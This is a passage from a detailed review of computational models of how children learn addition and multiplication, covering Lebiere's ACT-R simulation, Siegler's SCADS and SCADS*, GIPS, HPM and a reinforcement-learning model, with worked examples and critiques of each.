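The four-to-one ratio between small and large problems comes from Hamann and Ashcraft (1986). The total amount of practice is less certain. For another simulation in the dissertation, Lebiere assumed half a million problems at about 100 a day, roughly nine times the daily rate of the lifetime simulation. The total affects the mix of strategies less than the ratio does. Nine times as much practice over the same period would add about 2.2 to every chunk's base-level activation, which a higher threshold could cancel, but no single threshold can cancel a difference in practice between problems.

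In the training study *Arithmetic learning in advanced age*, both younger and older adults performed better on problems they had practised 90 times than on those they had practised 30 times. This is stronger evidence that repetition improves performance than the textbook counts are, since textbook writers may include fewer large problems because children find them hard. The study does not establish that frequency explains the whole difference between small and large problems, and *The neural bases of the multiplication problem-size effect across countries* describes the causes of that difference as still under debate.

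### Size, ties and the school years

People are slower and make more mistakes on larger problems even when they recall the answers. A counting model cannot explain this *problem-size effect* for recalled answers. In Lebiere's model, the effect arises because people practice smaller problems more, which makes the chunks that store those answers more active and therefore faster and more reliable to retrieve.

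Problems that contain a zero are an exception, because they are about equally hard whatever the other number is. The model matches this result because Lebiere added two special rules, one for a zero in first place and one for a zero in second place, which give the answer directly.

*Ties*, such as 3+3, are easier than other problems of similar size. Because both numbers in a tie are the same, all the spreading activation in the model comes from one number and makes the matching fact more active. Davies reports that this did not work fully in the lifetime simulation. Lebiere added a rule that recodes a tie as the number and a "double" sign, so that 3+3 becomes, in effect, "3 plus double", and cited evidence that people process ties more deeply. The model's tie advantage therefore comes partly from spreading activation and partly from the added rule.

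To model changes over the school years, Lebiere used data that Mark Ashcraft published in 1987. Children in higher grades answered faster, and the gap between their times on large and small problems was narrower. In the model, both changes come from growth in base-level activation, as in the example above, where the gap fell from .50 to .33 seconds. But Lebiere modelled these data with retrieval alone, and that version overestimated how much children improve on large problems. Davies suspects this was because it left out counting.

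The model also reproduced young children's accuracy in adding numbers from 0 to 5, again with retrieval alone. Davies describes the match as very precise but notes that Lebiere ran no statistical test. In multiplication, the model reproduced the ease of problems with a 5, whose answers always end in 0 or 5. It did not reproduce the advantage people have when they multiply even numbers.

#### Where the errors come from

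According to Buwalda and colleagues, Lebiere's ACT-R model makes multiplication errors in three ways. As in Siegler's simulations, it can make a mistake in repeated addition or retrieve a wrong answer it stored after an earlier mistake. It can also retrieve a correct fact that belongs to another problem, such as 3×4=12 when the problem is 3×5, so it can give a wrong answer even if it has never miscalculated.

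Buwalda and colleagues tested these ideas on a much larger set of errors than Lebiere had used. Their data came from Math Garden, a Dutch practice website for primary school children, and covered 8,489,703 attempts at the 81 products from 1×1 to 9×9. About 10% of the answers were wrong. The researchers rebuilt the main parts of Lebiere's model in PRIMs, an architecture that extends ACT-R, and kept the standard parameter values.

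The rebuilt model did fairly well on 1×2, less well on 3×4 and badly on 6×9. Children's most common wrong answers to 6×9 were 45, 56, 63, 36 and 53. 45 is one nine too few, 63 is one nine too many, and 53 is probably a slip in addition. The children seem to have calculated on many of these trials, while the model mostly retrieved answers from memory.

That failure is only weak evidence against Lebiere, because the rebuilt version left out spreading activation and the differences in practice between problems, both of which his model depends on. The success on 1×2 is also limited. Children's most common mistake on that problem is to answer 1, which neither repeated addition nor partial matching explains well, so the researchers had to add a faulty rule that gives 1 instead of the other number.

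### How quickly errors should disappear

Lebiere compared how errors decline in his model and in two earlier ones. Ashcraft's 1987 model predicts an exponential decline, in which errors fall by the same proportion each year. Siegler and Shrager's model predicts that performance improves linearly until it reaches its ceiling. Lebiere's ACT-R model predicts a *power law*, in which errors fall by the same proportion each time the amount of practice doubles.

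With invented figures that agree for the first two years, the three curves look like this:

| Shape of the curve | Errors in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 4 | Year 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line | 40% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Exponential | 40% | 20% | 5% | 0.3% |
| Power law | 40% | 20% | 10% | 5% |

The power law follows from the equations. With steady practice, activation grows with the logarithm of time, and the odds of failure shrink exponentially as activation grows, so the odds fall as a power of time. In the 9+8 example, the odds of failure are about 8 to 1 after one year. Four times as much practice divides them by 16, and nine times as much divides them by 81.

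The curves differ most after years of practice, when only ACT-R still predicts a noticeable number of errors. Adults continue to make occasional mistakes and to use counting, which fits ACT-R's curve better than a straight line to perfect performance. But a curve for one problem is not enough to decide between the models, because a group average combines problems and people with different learning rates, which can change the curve's shape.

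### Three faults and their repairs

The lifetime simulation's errors differed from people's in some ways. It was too accurate on near-ties such as 6+7. When the model tries to retrieve 6+7, partial matching may produce 7+6=13 instead, which still gives the right answer. The penalty for this mismatch is small because 6 and 7 are similar. Retrieving 9+2=11 would help just as much on 2+9, but the model can seldom do so because 2 and 9 are so different. It should therefore make more errors the further apart the two numbers are. People's errors do not follow this pattern, and Davies does not describe a way to fix the discrepancy.

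A possible reason appears in the Math Garden data, where children make nearly the same mistakes, about equally often, on products such as 6×9 and 9×6. Buwalda and colleagues suggest that children learn early that the order of the numbers doesn't matter. A child who knows this about addition could use 9+2 to solve 2+9 just as easily as 7+6 to solve 6+7. Lebiere's model, however, connects the two orders only through how similar the two numbers are.

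The model also tended to answer 8 to 1+8 because of how it learned associations. When it finished 1+7, the goal contained 1, 7 and the result 8, so all three became cues for the fact 1+7=8. On 1+8, both the 1 and the 8 then made that fact more active. Lebiere changed the learning rule so that only the numbers present when a goal begins become cues, which excludes the 8 in 1+7=8. The change also makes sense independently of the data, since a person who needs the answer to 1+7 does not yet have the 8 to use as a cue.

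Counting caused a related problem. To solve 4+3, the model used facts such as "1 comes after 0" to keep track of its steps and "5 comes after 4" to raise the total, and it associated all of these facts with 4+3. Lebiere moved each step into a *subgoal*, a temporary goal within the main one, so that the associations formed in the subgoal instead.

### How the same mechanism can end in mastery or lasting error

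In a 1999 article, Lebiere formally analyzed the simulation as a dynamical system, one whose state at each moment determines how it changes next. What the model retrieves affects its memory, which affects what it retrieves later. Lebiere found that the final outcome of learning depends fundamentally on some of the architecture's parameters.

A simplified case shows how this can happen. Suppose memory holds a right and a wrong answer to the same problem, the model always retrieves one of them, and nobody corrects it. If practice on both has been similarly spread over time, the equations above give

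odds of the right answer = (uses of the right answer ÷ uses of the wrong answer)^(1/v)

With noise at s = .25, v is about .35 and the exponent is about 2.8. If the right answer has 60 uses and the wrong one 40, the model retrieves the right answer 76% of the time. This raises the right answer's share of future uses above 60%, which makes the model more likely to retrieve it again, and errors become steadily rarer. If the wrong answer starts with the 60 uses, the same process strengthens the wrong answer and the model learns the mistake.

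If the noise is much greater, with v at 2, a lead of 60 to 40 gives the right answer only a 55% chance. That lead shrinks with practice, and the model ends up giving each answer about half the time, so it does not master the problem even with a good start.

A low retrieval threshold, like a low confidence criterion in Siegler and Shrager's simulation, lets the model retrieve answers while a few early mistakes still make up a large share of its memory. A child whose learning mechanism is working normally could therefore keep making an error for years because of mistakes in the first weeks of practice. Correcting the error early should take far less practice than correcting it later.

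### Too many free parameters?

Taatgen (1999), in a favourable review of Anderson and Lebiere's book *The Atomic Components of Thought*, raised the possible criticism that ACT-R has too many mechanisms and adjustable parameters and gives modellers too much freedom in how they represent a task. A model with enough parameters can fit many patterns, including ones that people never show, so a good fit may be weak evidence about how the mind works.

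Lebiere defended his model partly by pointing out that he used a single set of parameter values for the whole lifetime. ACT-R modellers had also been agreeing on standard values across many tasks. Davies reports that the decay rate had become practically fixed and that the range for noise had narrowed. Lebiere added that connectionist models (neural networks) consist of little except adjustable parameters. That may be true, but it doesn't show that ACT-R has few enough parameters.

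His best argument is that when he varied the parameters, the values that fitted human data most closely also gave the best performance. A noise level of .25, for example, combined the fastest retrieval with the best accuracy, and it was already close to the usual value in ACT-R. Somebody who had never seen the human data could therefore have found this value by looking for the setting that makes the model best at arithmetic, which makes the fitted value close to a prediction. The result also suggests that human memory may be well adapted to this kind of learning.

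The argument applies only to numerical parameters that Lebiere could vary in this way. The rule for ties, the two rules for zero and the changes to the way associations form are not numerical parameters, and he made at least some of them after seeing where the model went wrong. Taatgen's complaint about freedom of representation therefore remains largely unanswered. What counts as the best performance also depends on the practice problems, which Lebiere also chose, although he had evidence for their frequencies.

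### What Lebiere wrote in

Lebiere wrote the rules for retrieval, counting and repeated addition by hand, as well as special rules for zeros and ties. He also supplied the measure of similarity between numbers and the frequency of each problem. ACT-R supplied the memory equations. Given these, the simulation gradually replaced counting with retrieval, kept counting for longer on large problems, showed a narrowing gap between large and small problems, and made many of the errors that people make.

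The model is built to always try retrieval before counting, and Mckenzie-Kerr's experiments cast doubt on this order. People could accurately predict within 850 milliseconds whether they would recall an answer or calculate it, which he took as evidence that they choose a method before they start to solve the problem. Uittenhove and colleagues question whether retrieval replaces counting at all, as does *Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development*.

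Lebiere's simulated child is also more advanced than a real beginner, because it uses the min strategy from the start. The simulation can show when a child will stop counting to solve 9+8, but not how the child learned to start counting at nine.

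## SCADS and earlier production systems: how new counting strategies are discovered

Most studies of children's arithmetic test the children months or years apart. Such a study can show that a child who counted from one in the autumn counts up from the larger number in the spring, which is called the min strategy, but not how the child acquired it. In the late 1980s, Siegler and Jenkins followed a few young children through about 30 sessions of addition and identified the strategy each child used on every problem, so they could find the problem on which a child first used min and examine what happened just before and after. Their findings became the test for simulations that produce new strategies.

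### Thirty sessions of addition

Siegler and Jenkins chose four- and five-year-olds who could already add by retrieval and by the sum strategy, which counts everything twice. None of the children showed any sign of the min strategy on a pretest. According to Siegler and Araya's chapter in Kail, the children practised for 11 weeks, with roughly three sessions a week and seven problems a session. The researchers filmed the children and asked them after each problem how they had solved it. Jones and VanLehn (1991), in *Strategy Shifts Without Impasses*, add that the researchers told the children whether each answer was right and gave them a gold star for each correct one.

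For the first seven weeks, no addend was larger than five. In the eighth week, the researchers introduced "challenge problems" such as 24+3 and 2+23. Kindergartners can't realistically solve these by counting out both numbers on their fingers, but they can solve them fairly easily by counting up from the larger number. In the last three weeks, the children got a mix of small problems, challenge problems and some in between, such as 9+3.

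Seven children discovered the min strategy, some within five sessions and others only between the 25th and the 30th. In 1988, while the study was still running, Siegler reported that it had nine children. Jones and VanLehn, who worked from the finished study, reported eight, which is probably the better figure.

After discovering the min strategy, the children at first used it on only 15% of the trials on which they counted. Within two sessions of the first challenge problems, this rose to 65%, and the gain lasted when ordinary problems such as 7+4 returned. Children who could describe the strategy also took it up more quickly. Jones and VanLehn report that children who seemed aware of their new strategy went on to use it on about 60% of counting trials, and the others on less than 10%. Awareness may lead children to use a strategy more, but children with a better grasp of numbers might also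 be more likely both to notice a new method and to use it.

#### Did the hard problems cause the discovery?

The sources disagree about whether the challenge problems led children to discover the min strategy. In his 1988 report, Siegler writes that the problems strongly promoted both its discovery and its use. Siegler and Araya write that children who had not yet discovered min tended to give up on them. Jones and VanLehn state that no child first used min on a challenge problem, but the list they quote of problems on which children first used it includes 1+24.

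*Strategy Discovery in Kindergartners Solving Addition Problems* (Grupe and Bray, 1997) reports that 71% of the discoveries in Siegler and Jenkins's study came on small problems, 14.5% on larger problems and 14.5% on challenge problems. With seven discoverers, those shares correspond to five children, one and one. Most children therefore discovered the min strategy on problems they could already solve, and at most one discovered it on a challenge problem.

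Grupe and Bray studied 27 kindergartners in Alabama, who solved 12 problems in each of two weekly sessions for 12 weeks. Half of the problems were small, a quarter had one addend between six and nine, and a quarter were challenge problems. The children discovered the min strategy equally often on all three types. Since there were twice as many small problems as problems of either other type, children were twice as likely to discover the strategy on any given harder problem as on any given small one. The difference from Siegler and Jenkins's result may arise because the Alabama children met hard problems from the first session, whereas the earlier group met them only after seven weeks. Difficulty may make discovery more likely, but children do not need to fail first, since in both studies they usually discovered strategies while answering correctly.

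#### Strategies the children never tried

The children in Siegler and Jenkins's study each solved between 140 and 210 problems, and none ever used a strategy that misrepresents addition, such as counting the first number twice and ignoring the second, which would give 4 for 2+5. If children found new strategies by trying random changes to old ones, they should have tried many like this.

Siegler and Jenkins proposed that before children discover min, they have a *goal sketch*, a rough idea that any way of adding must represent both addends and combine them into one answer. In 1994 Siegler and Kevin Crowley tested this by having a puppet add in three ways in front of five-year-olds, who then judged how smart each way was. Children who did not yet use min rated it much smarter than counting the first addend twice, and slightly smarter than the sum strategy, which they used most. The experiment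 shows that five-year-olds can tell a sound strategy from an unsound one when someone else demonstrates it, but it is less direct evidence that they screen their own ideas in the same way before acting on them.

### A procedure that edits itself

Robert Neches had already built a simulation that turns the sum strategy into min. *HPM* (Neches, 1981) describes a production system that records everything it does in chronological order, along with the goal each action served. Editing rules detect informative patterns in this history and build new production rules that replace or bypass old ones.

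Jones and VanLehn quote one of these editing rules from Neches's 1987 account. If one part of a procedure produces a result that no other part uses before the procedure ends, the system changes the procedure to stop producing that result. Such a rule can apply to the sum strategy, because the child reaches a total for each hand and then counts again from one without adding those totals together. Neches showed that this rule and two others were enough to turn the sum strategy into the min strategy.

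Jones and VanLehn raise two objections to HPM. First, HPM must pass through two intermediate strategies to reach min. Siegler and Jenkins looked for both in their data. One appeared on six trials, all by one child who had already discovered min, and the other never appeared. Second, HPM has to store an extremely detailed record of its own actions, including past attempts, indefinitely. Neches himself asked how this could fit with people's limited ability to report what they have done.

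### Learning without getting stuck

Many theories of learning in the 1980s relied on *impasses*. An impasse occurs when none of the steps a problem solver considers relevant will achieve its goal. The solver finds some way out and stores it, so that it will not get stuck there again. Newell's Soar architecture learns this way. But a child who adds correctly with the sum strategy has no impasse to resolve, and some of the children had already solved the same problem on which they later discovered min. They took longer than usual on that problem and on the ones just before it, although those problems were not especially hard for them.

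Jones and VanLehn built GIPS (General Inductive Problem Solver) to learn both with and without impasses. It has 16 *operators*, which are steps such as raising a finger or ending the count on one hand. Each operator has *preconditions*, things that must be true before GIPS carries it out. Each also has a statistical record of the features that were present when the step succeeded or failed. GIPS uses the record to calculate a score:

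score = prior odds × sufficiency of each feature that is present × necessity of each feature that is absent

*Sufficiency* is how strongly the presence of a feature favours taking the step, and *necessity* is how strongly its absence counts against taking the step. If the score is above 1, GIPS tries the step even when some preconditions are unmet. Otherwise, it tries to satisfy them first.

One operator in GIPS ends the count on the first hand when the number for that hand is five. At the start, GIPS applies it when the spoken count reaches "five". Five fingers are always up at that point, so the sufficiency of "five fingers are up" keeps growing. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that the prior odds are .5 and the necessity of the spoken "five" is .1. When five fingers are up but "five" has not yet been spoken, a sufficiency of 4 for the fingers gives a score of .2, and GIPS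 continues the count. Once practice has raised the sufficiency to 25, the score is 1.25 and GIPS ends the count early. The attempt succeeds, so GIPS deletes the spoken "five" from the operator's preconditions.

That deletion changes the strategy. GIPS no longer treats the spoken count as belonging to one hand, so it does not go back to zero before the second hand and does not recount everything at the end. It counts straight through, which is the shortcut-sum strategy. Another premature attempt of the same kind later leads to min:

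| Strategy | When GIPS stops counting out a first number of 5 |
| --- | --- |
| Sum, at first | When the spoken count is 5 |
| Sum, after practice | When the spoken count is 5 and five fingers are up |
| Shortcut sum | When five fingers are up |
| Min | At once, because the number for this hand is 5 |

Min also requires putting the larger number first, and GIPS learns to do this from errors. During the shortcut sum on 2+5, the spoken number no longer matches the number of fingers on the second hand. Jones and VanLehn assumed that this mismatch confuses children, so they made GIPS fail some of the time when the larger number was on the second hand. GIPS then learned to prefer the smaller number there. If it reaches the last row of the table before it has learned this preference, it counts up from whichever number comes first, as one child in the study did on six trials.

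In the journal version, *Acquisition of Children's Addition Strategies*, Jones and VanLehn (1994) argue that the structural differences between sum and min are so intricate that standard learning algorithms that only reorganise existing knowledge could not easily get from one to the other. GIPS makes this transition and produces the intermediate strategies that Siegler and Jenkins observed. It needs far less memory than HPM because it can discard its solution path as soon as it has updated its records.

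GIPS contains no principles of addition, and Jones and VanLehn conclude that children need no innate understanding of addition to avoid bad strategies. They point out that the children, like GIPS, received feedback. But the children learned whether their final answer was right, whereas GIPS prompts its user to say whether an individual step has succeeded, and can back out of a bad step before it produces a wrong answer. With feedback only on the final answer, GIPS would presumably have to complete some flawed strategies to discover that they were flawed, which the children never did.

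In the 1991 version, Jones and VanLehn gave GIPS the habit of saying a number whenever it raises a finger, to save time, although they believed GIPS could have learned it. They did not model retrieval, or how children gradually use the min strategy on more problems after discovering it.

### How SCADS finds a new strategy

Siegler and Shrager's earlier simulations learn by association, so they can choose well among strategies but cannot acquire new ones. Neches's system revises its own procedures but does not explain, as those simulations do, why children keep using several strategies at once. Crowley, Shrager and Siegler argued that neither kind of mechanism alone can explain both the variety in children's strategies and the limits on that variety, and proposed a model in which the two interact and compete. Shrager and Siegler's *SCADS* (Strategy Choice and Discovery Simulation) implements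 this proposal.

SCADS keeps the whole of Siegler and Shipley's Adaptive Strategy Choice Model, including novelty points, and starts with retrieval and the sum strategy. To these, Shrager and Siegler added a *metacognitive* system, meaning one that works on the simulation's own strategies and not on the sums. It operates in five steps:

1. **Practice frees attention.** Each strategy is a sequence of operators, such as counting out one addend, and each operator has a strength that grows with use. When an operator's strength is below a threshold, which varies randomly from trial to trial, SCADS has to spend attention on supervising it. When the strength is above the threshold, that attention is free.
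2. **Free attention goes to the trace.** SCADS keeps a record of the operations it used on the problem it has just solved, and examines this record when it has attention to spare.
3. **It removes redundant steps.** If the trace contains the same work twice, SCADS proposes a strategy without one of the two sets of operators.
4. **It fixes a better order.** SCADS at first chooses arbitrarily which addend to count first. If its records show that one order is faster and more accurate, it proposes a strategy that always uses that order.
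5. **A filter checks the proposal.** The *metacognitive filter* rejects any strategy that does not represent both addends, or whose total does not include both. SCADS never tries a rejected strategy. One that passes joins the repertoire and competes with the others.

Suppose the threshold in the first step is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An operator with a strength of .2 would then run unsupervised on 20% of trials, and one with a strength of .9 on 90%. SCADS therefore makes most of its discoveries when it is carrying out its old strategy well. Discovery doesn't depend on errors, so SCADS can find a new strategy just after answering an easy problem correctly.

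#### From sum to min on 2+5

The route from sum to min on 2+5 looks like this:

| Strategy | Spoken count | Counts | What SCADS can change next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | "1, 2"; "1, 2, 3, 4, 5"; "1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7" | 14 | Every finger gets counted twice, so it removes one set of counts |
| Shortcut sum, smaller number first | "1, 2", then on through "3, 4, 5, 6, 7" | 7 | Its records favour starting with the larger number |
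| Shortcut sum, larger number first | "1, 2, 3, 4, 5", then on through "6, 7" | 7 | The first five counts only arrive at a number the problem already contains |
| Min | "6, 7" | 2 | |

The two versions of the shortcut sum take the same number of counts, so it isn't obvious why one should work better. Siegler and Araya attribute the difference to SCADS continuing a count faster and more accurately when the second part starts from a larger number. Jones and VanLehn's idea about mismatched fingers suggests why this might also be true of children. When a child adds 2 and 5, the spoken number differs from the number of fingers raised on the second hand for five counts if the child starts with 2, but for only two if the child starts with 5.

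The shortcut sum matters because it gives SCADS evidence that counting each object once can produce the right answer, as well as the data on addend order. SCADS always found it before min. Removing redundant steps can also produce a faulty strategy. If SCADS deleted the steps that count out the 5 and kept both counts of the 2, the result would be 4. The filter would reject this proposal because it omits the 5.

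### Eight parallels with children

According to its authors, *SCADS* resembles the children in at least eight ways:

1. It uses several strategies over long periods.
2. It chooses among them adaptively.
3. It discovers the same strategies as children.
4. It discovers them in the same order.
5. It makes its discoveries without trial and error.
6. It makes them without having failed first.
7. It uses a new strategy on only a narrow range of problems at first.
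8. It uses the strategy more widely after challenging problems.

These parallels are not equally strong evidence for the simulation. Shrager and Siegler inherited the first two from the earlier strategy choice model. The fifth follows from the filter, which they included because the children had not tried any invalid strategies. The sixth follows because the program looks for new strategies when it has spare attention, not when it fails. The third and fourth are more impressive, because Shrager and Siegler did not write the shortcut sum or min strategies into the program, although they knew which strategies the editing rules had to reach. The last two result from competition between strategies. A new strategy has to build up a performance record while competing with established ones, and a problem such as 2+23 severely worsens the sum strategy's record but not min's.

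The match is also only qualitative. SCADS discovered min on all 30 of its runs, whereas one or two of Siegler and Jenkins's children never did. *Two Plus Three Is Five* (Hansen, McKenzie and McClelland, 2014) notes that SCADS moves from one strategy to the next much faster than the children. The model's mechanisms can produce the right strategies in the right order, but they do not yet explain why a child who has discovered min, and can even say why it saves counting, keeps using slower methods for so many weeks.

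### Discovering that 18+16−16 needs no arithmetic

Siegler and Araya extended SCADS to problems of the form A+B−B, such as 18+16−16, and called the new version SCADS*. A person who sees that adding and subtracting the same number changes nothing can answer 18 without calculating. Siegler and Araya tested SCADS* on data from a 1998 study in which Siegler and Elsbeth Stern investigated whether children can make a discovery before they are aware of it.

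The task suits this question because the two ways of solving it take very different times. *From Unconscious to Conscious Insights* (Siegler, 2006) defines the *shortcut* as answering A within four seconds and reporting that no adding or subtracting was necessary. A child who answers A within four seconds but reports having calculated has used the *unconscious shortcut*. Of the children's times, 92% were either four seconds or less or eight seconds or more.

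Siegler and Stern tested 39 German second graders and kept the 31 who did not use the shortcut in the first session. The children then had one session a week for seven more weeks. In four of these sessions, one group received only A+B−B problems, while the other received half A+B−B problems and half problems such as A+B−C, where the shortcut does not work. In the last session, all the children had new problems that looked similar. The shortcut worked on some, such as A−B+B, but not on others, such as A+B+B.

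Nearly 90% of the children used the unconscious shortcut before the conscious one. In the group that received only A+B−B problems, average times fell from 12 seconds on the three trials before a child first used the unconscious shortcut to 2.7 seconds on the trial when the child first used it, and did not fall further when children began to report the shortcut. On the three trials just before a child's first report, this group used the unconscious shortcut 80% of the time, compared with 9% over the whole study.

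"Unconscious" here means only that the children did not describe what they had done. Siegler and Araya argue that the children were not hiding the method or lacking the words for it, and general reluctance or limited vocabulary does seem unlikely, since most reported it within a few more trials. But a child might still need a few successes before admitting to an adult that they had skipped the calculation.

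#### Two strategies that look like five

Siegler and Stern had identified five strategies. Besides calculation and the two versions of the shortcut, they found *negation*, in which a child adds A and B, usually on their fingers, then puts down all the fingers for B at once and says A. In the fifth, children answered slowly but explained their answers by the shortcut. SCADS* produces all five patterns from only two strategies, calculation and the shortcut, because one can interrupt the other.

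SCADS* starts out able to add and subtract, and with the rule that any number minus itself is zero. On 18+16−16 it develops like this:

1. **Calculation.** It works from left to right and gets 34, then 18. It has no attention to spare for anything else.
2. **Negation.** Practice frees some attention, mostly towards the end of a problem. After adding 18 and 16, SCADS* reaches the last number, breaks off, notes that 16−16 is zero and answers 18.
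3. **A slow shortcut.** Success with the shortcut at the last number makes SCADS* more likely to choose it there on the next problem. This effect, called *priming*, gradually spreads to the numbers further left, so the interruption can come earlier, while SCADS* is still adding.
4. **The unconscious shortcut.** SCADS* compares the last two numbers before it does any arithmetic, and answers 18 at once.
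5. **The conscious shortcut.** It does the same and can also report it.

The stages overlap, and many runs reach the shortcut before they show the slow version. The change from the fourth stage to the fifth depends on a separate quantity:

verbalization activation = duration of the strategy's longest operation × number of times SCADS* has used the strategy

SCADS* can report a strategy when this product exceeds a threshold that varies from trial to trial. In an invented example, the threshold is 5, the longest operation in a calculation takes 8 seconds and the longest in the shortcut takes 1 second. SCADS* could report calculating after one use but would need six uses of the shortcut to report it. The formula reflects the assumptions that people find slow operations easier to describe and that repetition helps. Siegler and Araya built the formula to produce an unconscious stage, so the existence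 of that stage does not confirm the formula.

Two further mechanisms affect how SCADS* uses the shortcut after discovering it. Between sessions, the strengths of the strategies drift back towards each other, which represents a week of forgetting. SCADS* also records which features of a problem go with unusually fast, correct answers. It initially includes irrelevant features, such as the colour of the numbers, but learns that the relevant feature is whether the last two numbers are equal.

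#### How well it fits

Siegler and Araya ran SCADS* 50 times on the children's problems, with random variation in how fast it learned and how easily it could interrupt itself. They did not adjust the values to get the closest possible fit. Some of the results were as follows:

| Measure | Children | SCADS* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discovered the conscious shortcut | 91% | 100% |
| Discovered the unconscious shortcut | 93% | 81% |
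| Conscious shortcut in session 6, after only A+B−B problems | 69% | 73% |
| Conscious shortcut in session 6, mixed problems | 25% | 26% |
| Conscious shortcut in session 7, group that had received only A+B−B | 34% | 47% |
| Conscious shortcut in session 7, mixed group | 32% | 34% |
| Wrongly applied the shortcut to new problems, A+B−B group | 66% | 56% |
| Wrongly applied the shortcut to new problems, mixed group | 28% | 32% |

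In session 7, both groups received mixed problems. The first group's use of the shortcut fell by half among the children and by about a third in SCADS*. In the simulation, use fell because the strategy had lost strength over the week and the mixed problems no longer primed it on every trial.

On 30% of runs with only A+B−B problems, SCADS* reported the shortcut without first using it unconsciously. Siegler and Araya suspect this happened because they let the reporting threshold vary too much. SCADS* also sometimes subtracted the third number before adding the second, which nobody had observed in children. However, a child who did this might look much like one who calculated in the usual order.

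SCADS* reproduced all nine of the findings from this study that Siegler and Araya set out to reproduce. Since they added six mechanisms to SCADS for the purpose, this shows that the combination is sufficient, not that children's minds work this way. The more useful result is that the model reduces five strategies to two. In SCADS*, negation is calculation that the shortcut interrupts late, although a researcher who lists strategies by watching children would record it as a separate method that a child selects at the start of a problem. Siegler and Araya had not expected this when they began modelling, and it suggests looking for interrupted procedures behind other apparently separate strategies.

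The new problems also show a limit to children's good judgement. Children who had received only A+B−B problems used the shortcut on about two-thirds of the problems where it gives the wrong answer. SCADS* makes this mistake partly because it forms the overly general rule of answering A whenever any two numbers are equal. Siegler and Jenkins's finding that children used no invalid strategies therefore does not extend to arithmetic in general, and the filter in SCADS* does not block every flawed strategy.

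### What the modellers wrote in

Shrager and Siegler built retrieval and the sum strategy into SCADS, and the simulation produced the shortcut sum and min strategies. By explaining the origin of these two strategies, it partly fills the gap Siegler identified in 1988. Giving SCADS the sum strategy is reasonable because the children had learned it before the study began.

The two editing rules are also handwritten, but they are not specific to counting or addition. Removing repeated work and settling on the better order could improve many other procedures, and Siegler and Araya used the removal of redundant steps again in SCADS*. The filter is more specific to its task. In SCADS it requires a strategy to include both addends, and in SCADS* to use every number in the problem exactly once. Simulating another kind of problem might require a different version. The puppet experiment suggests that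 five-year-olds have this sort of knowledge, but, as Hansen and colleagues object, the model does not explain how they acquire it. GIPS works without a filter only because its user judges its steps. In SCADS*, the rule that a number minus itself is zero already contains much of the insight that the simulation later discovers.

The editing rules also restrict what SCADS can discover. One deletes steps and the other fixes their order, so neither can add anything that the sum strategy does not already contain. For example, a child can solve 9+4 by working out 10+4 and subtracting one. SCADS cannot discover this strategy by shortening or reordering finger counting, because the strategy introduces a new number and a subtraction.

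## Discovery without a filter: reinforcement learning and program induction

The metacognitive filter in SCADS rejects any proposed strategy that leaves out an addend. Hansen and colleagues object that children would need to know a good deal about addition to apply this test, but these children are still learning to add. A model that starts with the filter therefore assumes part of what it is meant to explain.

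Two later models discover the same strategies without a filter. Hansen and colleagues (2014) used *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. *Rational cascades in strategy discovery* (Giles, Perfors and Mollica, 2026) used *program induction*, in which a learner infers from examples which short program is most likely correct.

### Can children judge a strategy they don't use?

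The best evidence for the filter is Siegler and Crowley's puppet experiment, in which five-year-olds who did not yet use the min strategy preferred it to an invalid one. Siegler and Crowley also found that nine-year-olds who never used forks in tic-tac-toe, which are moves that threaten two lines at once, still judged forking smarter than their own approach of completing a line or blocking the opponent. Children can apparently recognise a good method before they use it, in other tasks as well as arithmetic.

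A later study, *The application and development of an addition goal sketch* (2006), found less of this ability. Baroody, Tiilikainen and Tai interviewed 20 kindergartners about how they added and asked them to evaluate correct and incorrect procedures. If children have the rough idea of addition that Siegler's model gives them, they should accept counting on from a number as correct even when they don't do it themselves. The results did not support this prediction.

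The two findings may be compatible, since a child can think one method smarter than another without being sure that it is correct. Twenty children is also a small sample. Baroody and colleagues still hold that children need concepts. They argue that a child needs a qualitative leap in understanding to learn or evaluate counting on, which is more than the filter requires.

### The biased exploration model

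Crowley, Shrager and Siegler had ruled out trial and error because the children never used an invalid strategy. Hansen and colleagues reply that children do not explore at random. Before they learn to add, they practise reciting the numbers while raising fingers, saying how many things are in a set, and handing over a given number of things. The sum strategy, which the children's preschool taught them, combines these routines. To add 2 and 3, a child "gives" two fingers, "gives" three more and then says how many there are.

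The model covers the ten problems with sums up to 5, from 1+1 to 4+1. For each problem it has a table of six rows and six columns. The row is the number of fingers raised, from 0 to 5, and the column is the last number spoken. Each cell is a *state*, and it holds five numbers that set how inclined the model is to take each of five actions:

1. Count out the first addend on fingers.
2. Count out the second addend on fingers.
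3. Count all the raised fingers.
4. Raise one more finger and say the next number.
5. Give the last number spoken as the answer.

The first three actions are whole routines. When the model selects one, it first tries to recall how the routine ends, and counts only if that fails. For example, it may recall what three raised fingers look like and put them up at once. It also tries to recall the answer to the whole problem before it does anything else. Both kinds of recall use the distributions of associations from Siegler and Shrager's simulation.

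#### How a habit of counting limits the errors

The model converts its inclinations into probabilities with the *softmax* function:

P(action) = e^(inclination to that action) ÷ sum of e^(inclination) over all five actions

Suppose on 2+3 the model has counted out the first addend, so two fingers are up and it has just said "two". The sum strategy continues with action 2. Hansen and colleagues also gave the model a weak preference for action 4, which continues the count, to represent the habit of counting. If we invent inclinations of 4 for action 2, 2 for action 4 and −1 for each other action, the model follows the sum strategy 87% of the time, goes on counting 12% of the time and does something else less than 2% of the time.

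One of those other actions is counting out the first addend again, which leads to the wrong answer 4. This invalid strategy is only one step away and nothing forbids it, but the model rarely takes that step because its counting habit leads it mostly to explore a step that happens to be useful.

#### Learning from a better result than expected

The model learns by an *actor-critic* method. The actor selects the actions, and the critic predicts how much reward will follow from each state. After each action, the model compares the prediction with what happened:

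error = r + γV(new state) − V(old state)

Here r is any reward received, V is the critic's prediction, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the error is positive, the action turned out better than predicted, and the actor becomes more likely to take it again. The critic also corrects its prediction.

For example, suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and loses 10% of its value with each count needed to reach it. After "1, 2", the sum strategy needs eight more counts on 2+3: three for the second addend and five to count everything again. The critic's estimate is therefore .9⁸, or .43. Counting straight on to 5, as in the shortcut-sum strategy, needs only three more counts and is worth .73. Once the critic has learned the values of the states along the way, counting on produces an error of +.30, so the model does it more often.

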